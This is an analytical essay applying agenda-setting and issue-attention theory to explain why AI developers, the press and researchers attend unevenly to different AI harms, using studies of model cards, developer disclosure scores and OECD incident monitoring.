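# Why some AI harms attract developer attention and others do not

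## What it means for a harm to be on someone's agenda

AI developers, the companies and other organisations that train and release AI models, study some of the harms their products can cause much more closely than others. The journalists, legislators and funders around them are also selective. Since the late 1960s, social scientists have studied how some problems get attention from newspapers, voters and governments while others of similar size do not, and most of the terms for discussing attention to AI harms come from their work.

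Developers can give some harms far more attention than others. Before releasing a new model, the leading developers test whether it could help somebody make a biological or chemical weapon. They seldom report on the conditions of the workers who label training data for the same models. These workers sort images, rate answers, and tag violent or sexual text so that a model can learn to avoid it, and they are often hired through contractors for low pay. Evidence about their conditions is easier to gather, because reporters can interview them, whereas the weapons case rests mainly on forecasts. The difference in attention is much less surprising given the possible scale of harm, because the release of a pathogen could kill a great many people.

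The two examples also differ in that bad working conditions for labellers are a harm, while chatbot-assisted weapons making is so far mostly a risk. A harm is damage that has occurred, whereas a risk is damage that may occur, which people judge by its likelihood and severity. Everyday talk of "AI harms" covers both. An incident is a particular event in which an AI system contributed to harm, such as a man's wrongful arrest after face-recognition software matched him to someone else's photograph. Years of low pay contain no obvious incident, so data labour is less likely to appear in incident databases, which are public collections of reported AI harms that editors compile mostly from news stories.

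Attention is harder to pin down, since an organisation has no mind. One workable approach is to look at how the organisation uses its resources. *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention* quotes Gardiner's characterisation of funding, space and time as the main "attentional resources" of most groups, with a newspaper's column inches and a gallery's wall space as examples. For a developer, the equivalents would be researchers' hours, computing power and pages in a published report.

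An agenda is the ranked set of issues that a group is attending to at a given time. The idea of ranking comes from *AIDS in the 1980s* (Rogers, Dearing and Chang, 1991), a study of how the epidemic became a public issue in the United States. *The rise and fall of global health issues* (Smith, Shiffman and colleagues, 2021) adopts a looser test from the political scientist John Kingdon, under which a subject is on the agenda if officials and the people close to them are paying it "some serious attention". Kingdon's test only separates the harms that are on the agenda from those that are not. A ranking can also describe the more common situation, in which a developer addresses several harms unequally, for example with a paragraph on labour conditions and forty pages on weapons.

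### The Chapel Hill study

Agenda-setting is the process by which one group's emphasis on an issue changes how important another group thinks it is. The term comes from a study of the 1968 US presidential campaign by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, two journalism researchers. They interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet committed to a candidate. They asked the voters what concerned them most, regardless of what politicians were saying, and sorted the answers into broad issues such as foreign policy, law and order, and civil rights. They also measured how much coverage these issues received in the newspapers, news magazines and television newscasts that reached the town. In their 1972 paper, they reported a correlation of 0.967 between prominent coverage of the issues and voters' judgements of their importance, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

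The result was about how important people considered an issue, not their opinions on it. Bernard Cohen had made the same distinction in 1963, when he wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is very good at telling them what to think about.

A correlation that high deserves some suspicion because McCombs and Shaw compared only a handful of broad categories. Montgomery College's *Agenda Setting Theory*, a textbook chapter, lists among the standing criticisms of the field that grouping stories and answers into very broad categories inflates the correlations. Later work found a weaker but still substantial relationship. Across the 1960s as a whole, news-magazine coverage correlated at 0.78 with answers to Gallup's question about the country's most important problem, and most other comparisons of this kind produce correlations of 0.5 or higher.

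The bigger problem was that McCombs and Shaw had data from only one point in time, so they couldn't tell why the press and the public agreed. Coverage may have influenced voters, or editors may have printed what they thought their readers already cared about. Or the Vietnam War and that year's riots may have shaped both the coverage and voters' concerns, in which case the press and the public would have agreed even if neither had influenced the other.

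Measurements over time help separate these possibilities. Rogers and his co-authors counted AIDS stories in six national news outlets each month to see whether *The New York Times* led the other five, as it had on some earlier scientific stories. For both the *Times* and the other five, they accounted for what the previous month's coverage predicted, then checked what the other's coverage added. Up to the end of 1986, the influence ran, if anything, from the other five outlets to the *Times*. Experiments can provide stronger evidence. Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder showed volunteers newscasts edited to emphasize a chosen problem, and the volunteers then rated that problem as more important.

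So the news does influence the public, as McCombs and Shaw suspected, though how much depends on the issue. The influence tends to be weaker when people experience a problem themselves, as they do with petrol prices. Very few people have met a data labeller or someone making weapons with a chatbot's help, so the news probably shapes a good deal of what the public thinks about both.

### Competition for limited room

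Agenda-setting research explains how emphasis on a problem spreads from one group to another, but it explains less about why the first group emphasised some problems over others. The best-known answer comes from the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk (1988), who treated public attention as a scarce resource. They described the places where people discuss problems as "public arenas", each with a finite "carrying capacity".

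Hilgartner and Bosk's list of arenas, which Maratea gives in full in *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, includes legislatures, courts, the cinema, the news media, religious organisations, the research community and private foundations. Each arena has its own limits, such as the number of columns in a newspaper, the hearing days available to a congressional committee or the money a foundation is free to spend. Individuals have limited time, and also limited "surplus compassion", Hilgartner and Bosk's term for the compassion people have for causes outside their own lives. Since there are always more problems than places for them, problems compete, and so do rival definitions of the same problem (the subject of framing theory).

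Drama and novelty help a problem compete for attention, at least until the audience has had enough. A problem also does better if it fits the culture's existing worries, suits powerful political and economic interests, or fits the working routine of the arena, such as a reporter's deadline. Success in one arena makes success in others more likely. Shaimaa and Bialous (2023), in *Mental Health Care Access Among Arab Immigrants in the United States*, summarise Hilgartner and Bosk as finding no substantial correlation between a problem's success in this competition and either the number of people it affects or the amount of harm it does.

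That is a strong claim, and a simple mathematical version shows how it could be true. Castaldo, Venturini and colleagues (2020), in *Junk News Bubbles*, give every topic in an arena a share of attention, with the shares adding up to one. At each step the model computes, for every topic:

next share = current share + α × (last change in share) + random noise

The number α sets how strongly the arena favours whatever is trending. With α at 0.5, a topic that has just gone from 4 to 6 per cent of attention moves to 7 per cent before noise. A topic that falls below zero is replaced by a new one. To represent limited room, the model then rescales all the shares to add up to one, so whatever one topic gains, the others lose. No topic in the model is more serious than any other, yet topics still surge and fade in waves, much as in the "issue-attention cycle" that Anthony Downs described in 1972.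 Castaldo and her co-authors call it a toy model, deliberately leave out shocks such as wars, and do not fit it to data. The model shows that large differences in attention can arise without differences in seriousness, but not whether seriousness affects attention in real life.

The history of AIDS coverage suggests that the number of people harmed affects media attention less than one would hope. By late July 1985 doctors had diagnosed more than 10,000 Americans with the disease, but the six outlets that Rogers and colleagues tracked had been running only about 14 stories a month between them. Then the film star Rock Hudson disclosed his illness, and a school in Indiana barred Ryan White, a 13-year-old with AIDS. Over the following years the outlets averaged 143 stories a month, though few of the extra stories were about Hudson or White. Rogers and colleagues argue that the press had treated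 the epidemic mainly as a story about gay men and about science, and that the two cases made it seem a threat to journalists' core audience.

The same monograph also corrects Hilgartner and Bosk. AIDS stayed on the news agenda for years, although the fierce competition they describe should have pushed it off within weeks. Rogers and his co-authors attribute its persistence to a steady supply of new information that let editors recast the issue, first as one of children at school and later as one of compulsory testing and privacy.

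The total amount of attention is also less fixed than the model implies. Smith, Shiffman and their co-authors checked whether COVID-19 crowded out attention to HIV/AIDS, diabetes and Alzheimer's disease in 2020, using data on aid money, drug trials, journal articles and news stories. Some indicators for the older diseases fell by as much as 21 per cent, but others rose by up to 41 per cent. *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media* (2026) followed the same users of the social network Bluesky through a new geopolitical conflict. Some topics competed with each other, some gained attention together, and part of the apparent shift reflected a change in who was taking part. It is therefore unsafe to assume that every hour of attention to one AI harm is taken from another.

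### Four agendas

A harm can rank high on one group's agenda and be missing from another's. Four groups matter most for AI, and researchers can observe each group's attention only through the traces it leaves.

| Agenda | What researchers count | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|
| News | Stories, front-page placement, minutes of airtime | Whether anyone read or believed the stories |
| Public | Survey answers, above all to open questions about the most important problem | Problems that pollsters never raise |
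| Policymakers | Bills, hearings, public spending | Private negotiation, and the difference between a gesture and a law |
| Developers | Research papers, published tests, staff and budgets | Work that the company keeps to itself |

The counts are not fully independent of each other. To measure public concern about AIDS, Rogers and his co-authors gathered 110 national polls with 1,084 questions on the subject. News organisations had commissioned 62 per cent of the polls, and there were only six polls in 1983 and none in 1984. Public concern is therefore partly unmeasured for the years when the press was least interested, which are the years one would most like to measure. Surveys about AI could easily have the same gap, since respondents asked to rank a list of AI dangers can only rank what is on it.

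Developers' attention is the hardest of the four to observe, and agenda-setting researchers have rarely studied anything like it. The nearest precedent is in global health, where Smith and colleagues treat the pharmaceutical industry as a separate arena and measure its priorities by the clinical trials that companies sponsor, which are listed in public registries. For AI, outsiders mostly have to rely on what each company decides to publish, and how much a company publishes about a problem may not reflect how many people it assigns to it.

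### Unequal attention and biased attention

Even if all four measurements were perfect and showed a hundred times more effort going into weapons risks than into data labour, they would establish only that attention is unequal, not that it is biased. Harms differ in severity, likelihood and tractability (how much an extra unit of effort would reduce them), and a sensible organisation would spread its effort unevenly for those reasons alone. Attention is biased when something else, such as publicity, profit or the habits of a profession, shifts it away from the distribution those three factors would support.

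Health researchers can count deaths and years of healthy life lost, but even they find it difficult to infer whether funding is misdirected. HIV/AIDS received nearly a quarter of the $41 billion of international health aid in 2019. Smith and her co-authors use estimates of about 950,000 annual deaths from HIV/AIDS, 1.4 million from diabetes and 2.5 million from Alzheimer's and other dementias. The money looks badly misdirected if judged by deaths alone, but a donor who wanted to save the most years of life might well choose HIV, because drugs keep people with HIV alive and stop them from infecting others, while medicine can do little to halt dementia.

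*Comparing priority received by global health issues* (Parashar, Nanda and colleagues, 2024) tracked diarrhoeal disease, tuberculosis, malaria and dengue fever from 2000 to 2022. Diarrhoeal disease had the highest burden of the four throughout, yet spending and clinical trials for it declined. Across the four diseases, priority "only occasionally" followed burden. The spending figure is a rough proxy, since the aid database has no separate entry for diarrhoea. The disease kills many small children and cheap rehydration salts treat it, so neither severity nor tractability explains the decline. Having a treatment already might justify fewer drug trials, but it is much harder to defend spending less on getting that treatment to people.

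AI has no common unit of this sort, and comparing a harm with a risk makes the problem worse. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that misuse of a model kills a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, enough to justify a large testing programme before anything has happened. If the chance is one in a hundred thousand, the expected toll falls to ten. We have no run of past cases from which to estimate the chance, so two honest people can disagree a hundredfold about how much attention the risk deserves. Expert judgement may be the best available substitute, but it often differs from public concern. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) started from the observation that risks which experts rate as fairly minor often provoke strong public concern. A developer that followed its own experts would end up with a different agenda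 from one that followed the public, and each could accuse the other of bias.

The developers' position looks weakest on tractability. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a capable model will never help a determined poisoner, but a company that pays a contractor for labelled data can write terms for wages, hours and counselling into the contract and publish them.

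## What developers report about their models, compared with the harms that occur

Most of what outsiders know about developers' attention to harm comes from the documents that accompany new models. The most common is the model card, a page on what a model does, how its developer trained and tested it, and what might go wrong. Large companies also publish longer technical reports, often called "system cards". Two research teams have studied large numbers of these documents. One compared the risks in model cards with harms reported in the news, and the other scored how much developers disclose about bias, energy use, labour and other social effects.

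### Half a million model cards

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) takes its cards from Hugging Face, a website where companies, universities and hobbyists share AI models. In July 2024 the site held 765,973 models, of which 461,181 had a card. The researchers found sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects in 64,116 cards, or 14 per cent. In 52,983 of these, the developer had left in the site's default text, which asks for information about risks. Others only pointed to another card. The remaining 9,668 cards, about 2 per cent of all those on the site, had substantive information about risk.

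The team used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to extract each risk as a short phrase. This produced 37,401 mentions, many of them identical, because people who adapt an existing model often keep its model card. After removing duplicates, partly by hand, the team had 2,863 distinct risks. Some were too vague to be useful, such as "makes mistakes", and others were very specific, such as "biases toward anime female characters".

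Rao and her co-authors then compared developers' concerns with researchers' views and with actual harms. To represent researchers' views, they used the MIT AI Risk Repository, which lists 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. The actual harms came from the AI Incident Database, whose volunteer editors group news reports by event. It held 869 incidents in January 2025. The comparison puts every risk and incident into one of seven categories.

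| Category | Share of developers' mentions | Share of incidents | Mentions ÷ incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% | 1.6 |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% | 1.5 |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% | 0.8 |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% | 0.2 |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% | 0.4 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% | under 0.5 |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% | 0.3 |

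The last column gives a rough attention ratio, which is a harm's share of developers' mentions divided by its share of incidents. A ratio of 1 means that developers mention a harm in proportion to how often it appears in the database. Malicious use accounts for 4 per cent of mentions and 22 per cent of incidents, so its ratio is about 0.18. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up 15 per cent of incidents. Because they are part of malicious use, they account for at most 4 per cent of mentions, so their ratio is 0.27 or lower.

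Developers write very little about fraud. Malicious use accounts for four per cent of the 37,401 mentions, or about 1,500, so at most one card in 300 mentions it. The low ratio is therefore not just the result of developers writing a great deal about bias, which would also reduce fraud's share of the total.

Researchers emphasise socioeconomic and environmental harms, such as job losses and the concentration of power. These harms make up 18 per cent of the risks in the MIT repository, more than four times their share of incidents. Rao and colleagues consider this emphasis forward-looking rather than misplaced, because such harms build up slowly and seldom produce an event that a newspaper can report.

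The paper also says that researchers neglect malicious use, but the evidence for that is much weaker. Malicious use accounts for 17 per cent of researchers' risks and 22 per cent of incidents, but people labelled the risks in the repository, whereas GPT-4o labelled the incidents. When the team tested GPT-4o on the repository, its labels matched the human ones 83 per cent of the time, and it placed 32 risks under malicious use that people had placed elsewhere. Those 32 risks are about three per cent of the 967 in the repository, which would account for more than half of the five-point gap, although GPT-4o may also have moved some risks out of that category. The comparison with developers doesn't have this problem, because GPT-4o labelled both the cards and the incidents, and labelling errors could not plausibly explain the difference between 4 per cent of developers' risks and 22 per cent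 of incidents.

### How far to trust the ratio

The ratio depends heavily on the list of incidents. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which also includes later entries from the same database, attributes 35 per cent of incidents to malicious actors, and 329 of the 426 incidents in that category involve fraud or manipulation. With those figures, the ratio for malicious use falls to about 0.11. This comparison is a little unfair to developers, who could not have written about the scams of 2025 in cards from July 2024. In *RiskNet* (2026), a separate dataset that also draws on news stories, fraud makes up just under 12 per cent of incidents, so the ratio for fraud could be as high as 0.34.

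Developers neglect fraud by all of these counts, but the results for other categories depend more on which count is used. Attacks on AI systems' own security make up about 1 per cent of incidents in Rao and colleagues' analysis and 9 per cent in *RiskNet*. Anyone relying on the 9 per cent figure would conclude that developers badly neglect security, while anyone relying on the 1 per cent figure would see little reason for concern.

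All of these lists depend on what the press chooses to cover. The AI Incident Database (2026) wrote in its roundup for February to April 2026 that deepfake scams "remain prominent in reporting and are therefore reflected in our ingestion trends". If reporters cover deepfakes more and wrongful benefit decisions less, the ratio for fraud will fall even if the same number of people lose money. According to TIME, a researcher who tracks incidents is working with the database on methods from disease surveillance, a field that has long dealt with incomplete reporting.

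Even a complete list would give each incident the same weight. Among Rao and colleagues' examples, a warehouse robot that ruptured a can of bear spray and injured workers counts the same as an image search for female chief executives whose first female result, after 11 rows of men, was a Barbie doll. The ratio also cannot be calculated for a risk that has not yet caused any incidents, because that would mean dividing by zero. It therefore cannot help decide whether developers put too much effort into the risk of biological weapons.

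The comparison also mixes different kinds of systems. The robot and the search engine are not models on Hugging Face, and 62 per cent of the models there process language, so many could not produce a deepfake video. The developer of a small program that sorts film reviews has no particular reason to warn about investment scams. Leading companies with closed models, which customers can use but not download, mostly document them elsewhere. The catalogue is therefore better evidence about the many people who share open models than about the few companies at the frontier. For companies, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) uses a more precise design. It matches each incident to the implicated company's corporate filing in force on that date and to the next one, so that the disclosures and the harm concern the same business.

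A smaller concern is that the comparison counts all 37,401 mentions, so a paragraph from a popular model card is counted again each time someone copies it into a new one. But the paper gives the same two leading shares, 44 and 37 per cent, for its catalogue of distinct risks, so copying probably doesn't explain the ranking.

### Why fraud falls through

Rao and colleagues suggest that developers miss fraud because it depends on what people do with a model. Developers can find many technical faults by testing the model. For example, one card in the catalogue warns about texts longer than 128 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), a limit its developer could discover by entering a longer text. In one case in the database, scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants to Canada. To foresee this, a developer would have to imagine the criminal, the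 script and the victims, none of which is part of the model.

The catalogue's closest entry to fraud is a warning about a text-to-video model that "outputs realistic faces". This is nearly useless as a description of fraud, since realistic faces could contribute to dozens of harms or to none. It also describes the model working as intended. Failures such as a misread sentence show up in ordinary testing because they lower a model's score, whereas a convincing fake face raises it.

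Some developers haven't considered their models' risks. In a design study for *RiskRAG* (2025), a tool that drafts risk sections for model cards, developers said they concentrate on technical documentation and often overlook the parts about risk. When the researchers showed them examples of risks for their models, they said they felt enlightened and inspired. Hobbyists with nothing to sell probably leave out risks through this kind of oversight rather than to hide bad news.

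Attention to misuse is growing from a very low level. Rao and her co-authors compared their data with an earlier snapshot of Hugging Face, from October 2022. The share of mentions about malicious use had risen fourfold, to 4 per cent, which they link to the spread of models that handle images and sound. Over the same period, the proportion of cards with any risk section fell from 17 to 14 per cent. They suspect this is because more and more models are adapted from others and reuse their documentation.

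### What developers leave to outsiders

Model cards on Hugging Face don't settle how the best-known developers behave. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025, updated for the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026) addresses this more directly. It studies social impact evaluations, meaning tests or disclosures about a model's effects on people and the environment, and separates those by the model's own developer (first-party) from those by outsiders (third-party).

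Between July and October 2025, the team gathered 186 reports that developers had published with new models and 248 sources published after release. Outsiders wrote 211 of the 248 sources. Developers wrote the other 37, of which 17 covered their own models and 20 tested rivals' models alongside their own. The team checked them all for seven subjects.

| Subject | What it covers | Release reports that mention it | Outside evaluations |
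|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | Hate speech, violence, culturally offensive material | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | Computing and infrastructure | 46% | 164 |
| Environmental costs | Energy use and carbon emissions | 41% | 154 |
| Disparate performance | Worse results for some groups, such as speakers of less common languages | 35% | 386 |
| Bias and representational harm | Stereotypes and harmful associations | 33% | 465 |
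| Privacy | Leaks of personal data from the training material | 17% | 162 |
| Data and moderation labour | Conditions of the people who label data and filter content | 8% | 0 |

Volunteers with a background in AI research scored each subject from 0 to 3. A report that left the subject out received 0, and a vague remark such as "we check for bias" received 1. A concrete result received 2 if it came with little explanation, and 3 if the report gave enough detail for a reader to understand how the developer got it. The rules were looser for environmental impact and financial cost, where a developer could receive 1 for naming the chips it used, since a reader could estimate both from that. Two people independently scored a sample of 390 items and gave the same score to 85 per cent of them.

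Developers' release reports averaged 0.77 and outside studies 2.64. Part of this gap comes from how the team collected the data. Every release report received seven scores, including a zero for each subject it omitted. An outside study entered the dataset only if it evaluated one of the subjects, so it was very unlikely to score zero. Of the 1,302 scores for release reports (186 × 7), 873 were zeros. Without those zeros, release reports averaged roughly 1.7, about a point below the outside studies.

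A regression that accounted for the developer, its country and the year showed the same pattern for the six subjects that outsiders also cover. The odds of a developer's report reaching any given level of detail were about a ninth of the odds for an outsider's report on financial costs, and about a hundredth on disparate performance. But the regression includes the same zeros, so it can't separate no reporting from poor reporting either. I would put more weight on the simpler finding that developers reported nothing in two-thirds of the cases where they could have.

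Google had the highest average, at 1.30, which is still closer to a vague mention than to a concrete result. Meta averaged 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. xAI scored zero on every subject for all three of its models.

A company with a low score may still publish a lot about safety. Reuel and her co-authors left out joint evaluations with specialist testers on subjects such as biological weapons, which fall outside their seven. Developers also publish many other tests, and *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* counted 519 evaluations in 75 system cards for frontier models, 68 per cent of them internal. A company that scores zero may still have looked into the matter. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report and published fairness results for it a year and a half later.

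### An uneven decline

Reuel and colleagues report that developers now disclose less than they used to, above all about the environment. Weighting their quarterly figures by the number of models gives an average environmental score of 1.7 for 2022, about 0.6 across 2023 and 2024, and 0.2 for the first three quarters of 2025. They date the significant drop to after the third quarter of 2023, but by these averages most of it had already happened by then.

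Some of the fall may have come from new developers rather than from existing ones reporting less. The dataset has 17 models from 2022 and 74 from 2024, and a company that never reported its emissions lowers the average as much as one that stopped. Meta kept reporting, and its eight models average 2.75 out of 3 on environmental costs. Some developers have also disclosed information after release. Environmental figures for Google's Gemini 2.0 and for Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, appeared six to eighteen months after the models did. The quarterly averages cover only release reports, so they treat these figures as missing, although the figures did come too late for customers who had already chosen a model.

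Comparing a company's reports with its earlier ones avoids the problem of newcomers, and by this measure the evidence that reporting has declined is stronger for bias. Meta reported in detail on bias in OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but made only vague remarks about it with its most recent release. The researchers saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

The average score for bias reporting across all developers fell from 0.94 in the first quarter of 2024 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the third. Scores for sensitive content and privacy also rose that quarter, but those for environmental costs and labour did not. Only 11 models were released that quarter, so four thorough reports could account for the entire bias score. The rise may be the start of a recovery or just reflect an unusual set of releases.

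*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scorecard of what major developers disclose, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The two averages aren't directly comparable because the 2025 edition introduced new criteria and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. xAI received 14, one of the lowest scores in the index's history.

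Release reports from government developers averaged 0.36, below those from companies and non-profits (both 0.56) and academic groups (0.77), and none mentioned privacy or labour. If commercial pressure were the only reason developers stayed quiet about harms, state-backed laboratories ought to do better than companies. But the government group has only 11 models, six of them from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the regression showed no reliable difference between government and industry. The low average is a reason to doubt that public ownership would fix the lack of reporting, but it does not prove that public ownership makes reporting worse.

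### Missing tests and missing incentives

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people to find out why developers leave so much out. Five worked at companies and the rest at non-profits, universities and a civil-society group. Their answers suggest that developers leave out some harms because nobody has a good test for them, and others, for which a test exists, because they gain nothing by publishing the result.

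Environmental costs are the clearest case of a missing incentive. Free software can estimate a model's emissions from its hardware and running time, and developers reported such figures in earlier years. An interviewee who develops evaluations at a Canadian company said that "the environment has become a touchy subject" and that companies afraid of looking bad "just don't report anything". An accurate estimate also requires the location of the data centre, which some cloud providers won't reveal, but that can't explain why a company would stop publishing even the rough figures it used to give.

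Developers have both the means and a strong reason to test for sensitive content. An interviewee at a start-up pointed out that people know more about how to measure it than about how to measure the other subjects, and automated classifiers can scan a model's output for toxic language, though not always accurately. Another interviewee, a university researcher, said that companies worry about their reputations and already manage toxicity as a corporate risk. We therefore can't tell from developers' behaviour alone whether ease of testing or fear of embarrassment matters more.

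Most outside evaluators have no chatbot to protect, yet they too concentrate on sensitive content, which accounts for 1,388 of their 2,719 evaluations, or 51 per cent. This suggests that harms that are easy to measure attract attention even without a commercial motive. The count exaggerates the effect somewhat, since a single leaderboard that tests fifty models adds fifty evaluations. Outsiders also mostly evaluate well-known American and Chinese models, presumably because more people use them and will read the results.

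How easy a harm is to measure can change. Toxicity is easy to measure now because researchers have built datasets and classifiers for it. An interviewee who evaluates models at a French company described designing new methods as "incredibly time consuming", so few people will do it for a harm that nobody asks about. A harm that is neglected early can therefore be left without a test, which then becomes a reason to keep neglecting it.

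Both causes seem to apply to bias. The university researcher said that bias depends so much on context that there are no proper evaluations for it. Yet outsiders have published 465 evaluations, so tests of some kind exist. Reuel and her co-authors scored how fully a report described an evaluation and deliberately did not judge whether the evaluation was sound. A test that considers only men and women, for instance, could get full marks even though it leaves out everyone else. An interviewee who works on model design at an American company was more candid about the incentive, saying that, given the political climate, bias is "something we downplay".

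Reuel and colleagues attribute developers' silence about privacy and labour mainly to a lack of reliable methods. I find this hard to accept for labour, because a developer doesn't need a benchmark to publish the terms it sets for its contractors. Yet only 15 of the 186 release reports mention labour at all. The paper itself lists several standards for disclosures about labour, including guidelines from the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society group, and the Fairwork principles from the Oxford Internet Institute. Judging whether conditions are fair takes more work, but most developers haven't even published the facts. Outsiders can't easily find these facts for a particular model, because they don't know which contractors worked on it. The explanation is only a little stronger for privacy, since outsiders have carried out 162 privacy evaluations.

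The American model designer gave a better explanation of why labour gets little attention, saying that evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Poor pay for labellers doesn't make a chatbot visibly worse, so few customers have a reason to ask about it.

The interviews can't establish how common such motives are. The researchers found participants through their own contacts and showed them charts of the results before asking for an explanation. This may have encouraged participants to explain a decline they hadn't noticed. The interviews also began in September 2025, the same quarter bias reporting went up.

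Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* offers some independent evidence that customers matter. It compares four companies that sell mainly to other businesses with nine that serve consumers or both markets. On questions about how they build their models, the four scored around five times as many points on average. A bank can demand documents before it signs a contract, while someone opening a free chatbot cannot. Thirteen companies are too few to rule out other differences between the groups as the cause. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, written by the index's team, attributes the pattern mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to incentives across the industry. Both explanations could be right if companies' customers influence that choice. But all thirteen companies, including those that sell to businesses,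 disclosed little or nothing about their models' environmental and social impact, so business customers have apparently not been asking about it.

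## How news coverage of AI harms rises and falls

Incident counts depend on what the press covers, and the press can lose interest in a harm that is as common as ever. The best-known account of how interest in a problem fades is the issue-attention cycle, which the American economist Anthony Downs described in a 1972 article about the environmental movement. Thingfinder's blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) quotes the article at length.

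### Five stages and three conditions

Downs's cycle begins with a pre-problem stage, in which a bad situation exists and some experts may already be worried, but the public has not noticed. He thought conditions were usually worse at this stage than when the public took an interest, and gave poverty and malnutrition in the United States as examples. In the second stage, often after a dramatic event such as a riot, people become alarmed and very confident that society can fix the problem quickly. In the third stage, people gradually learn what a solution would cost and how many people benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Smog, for instance, comes partly from cars that millions of people want to drive.

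In the fourth stage, interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and others get bored. By then, another problem is usually causing alarm. The final, post-problem stage is a long period of low attention with "spasmodic recurrences of interest". Agencies and programmes created during the alarm tend to survive, so Downs expected a problem that had been through the cycle to get more attention on average than one the public had never discovered.

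He thought a problem was likely to follow this path if it met three conditions. First, only a minority suffers from it, usually less than 15 per cent of the population. Second, the suffering comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Third, the problem is not exciting in itself, or no longer is.

Wrongful arrests after a face-recognition error fit these conditions fairly well. The American Civil Liberties Union has documented more than a dozen in the United States, which is a tiny number of people. Police forces value the software because it lets them quickly name a suspect. The first such arrest is also a better news story than the tenth. Downs would expect a burst of alarm, then a growing awareness that a ban would deprive the police of a tool they like, then a decline in public interest.

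Chatbot conversations about suicide meet only the first two conditions. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and a very large number of others find it useful. But the subject still produces dramatic events. A death can lead to a family's account, then a lawsuit, then a trial or a settlement, each of which is news. Downs's theory gives no particular reason to expect coverage of this harm to fade while that continues.

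The conditions are open to interpretation, since a wrongful arrest is dramatic too. They also can't be used to predict which problems will cause alarm. Data labour meets all three conditions, but it may never leave the first stage without an event to set off the second.

Downs based the cycle on his impressions, not on counts. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested it by recording 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had at least one clear peak decade. In five areas, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak than before it, which supports Downs's claim that a problem keeps some of the attention it gained. The five exclude housing, which also peaked in the 1940s but was quieter afterwards. Government reorganisations are a slow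 and indirect measure of attention, and they can't show whether newspapers lose interest in a subject within weeks.

### What the OECD's monitor counts

AI harms have a more detailed record. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor that searches the news daily for AI incidents and "hazards". The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to a harm but hasn't yet.

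The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor selects news stories. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. A small language model discards the ones that look irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The larger model then classifies each article, and the event takes the label that most of its articles receive. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones in the monitor and merges any that match.

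The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. After that, it is likely to record a new article about the same event as a separate event. This makes it poor for counting harms, because coverage of a lawsuit filed six months after an accident can create a second entry for the same accident. It is better as a record of attention, since a second entry often means that the press has returned to the story.

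The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, among them synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes take up a growing share of coverage, some come and go, and others, such as autonomous vehicles, take up a shrinking share.

### A smaller share of a larger total

A shrinking share is easily mistaken for a shrinking number of stories. Secondary accounts of the OECD study give an average of 92 incidents a month in 2022 and 324 a month in 2025. Over the same period, they report, autonomous vehicles fell from nearly 18 per cent of the total to under 8 per cent. Assuming that the percentages and the totals refer to the same set of incidents, the monthly numbers are:

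2022: 92 × 0.18 ≈ 17

2025: 324 × 0.08 ≈ 26

Because the later share is "under" 8 per cent, 26 is an upper limit for 2025. But the number would have fallen only if the share had dropped below about 5 per cent. Unless "under 8" is a very loose description, the press reported more incidents with autonomous vehicles in 2025 than in 2022, perhaps 50 per cent more.

In the OECD's figures, autonomous vehicles' share of news stories about AI going wrong fell by more than half between 2022 and 2025, but the number of stories about them rose. For a reader or editor with limited room for AI news, the subject would have taken up less of the coverage, while a transport regulator who reads every crash report would have had more to read. The figures therefore don't support the claim that reporters stopped covering autonomous vehicles.

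The total may also have grown for reasons that have little to do with harm. The OECD switched to language models for classification in November 2024 and has been reclassifying its older entries, so some of the increase could come from the change of method. AI is also more widely used. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count depends on how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often a given amount of use causes harm. It cites announcements from Waymo, a driverless taxi company, that put its total distance at 100 million miles in July 2025 and more than 200 million in February 2026. Waymo drove about as far in those seven months as in all its previous years, so its crashes could make the news more often while becoming rarer per mile.

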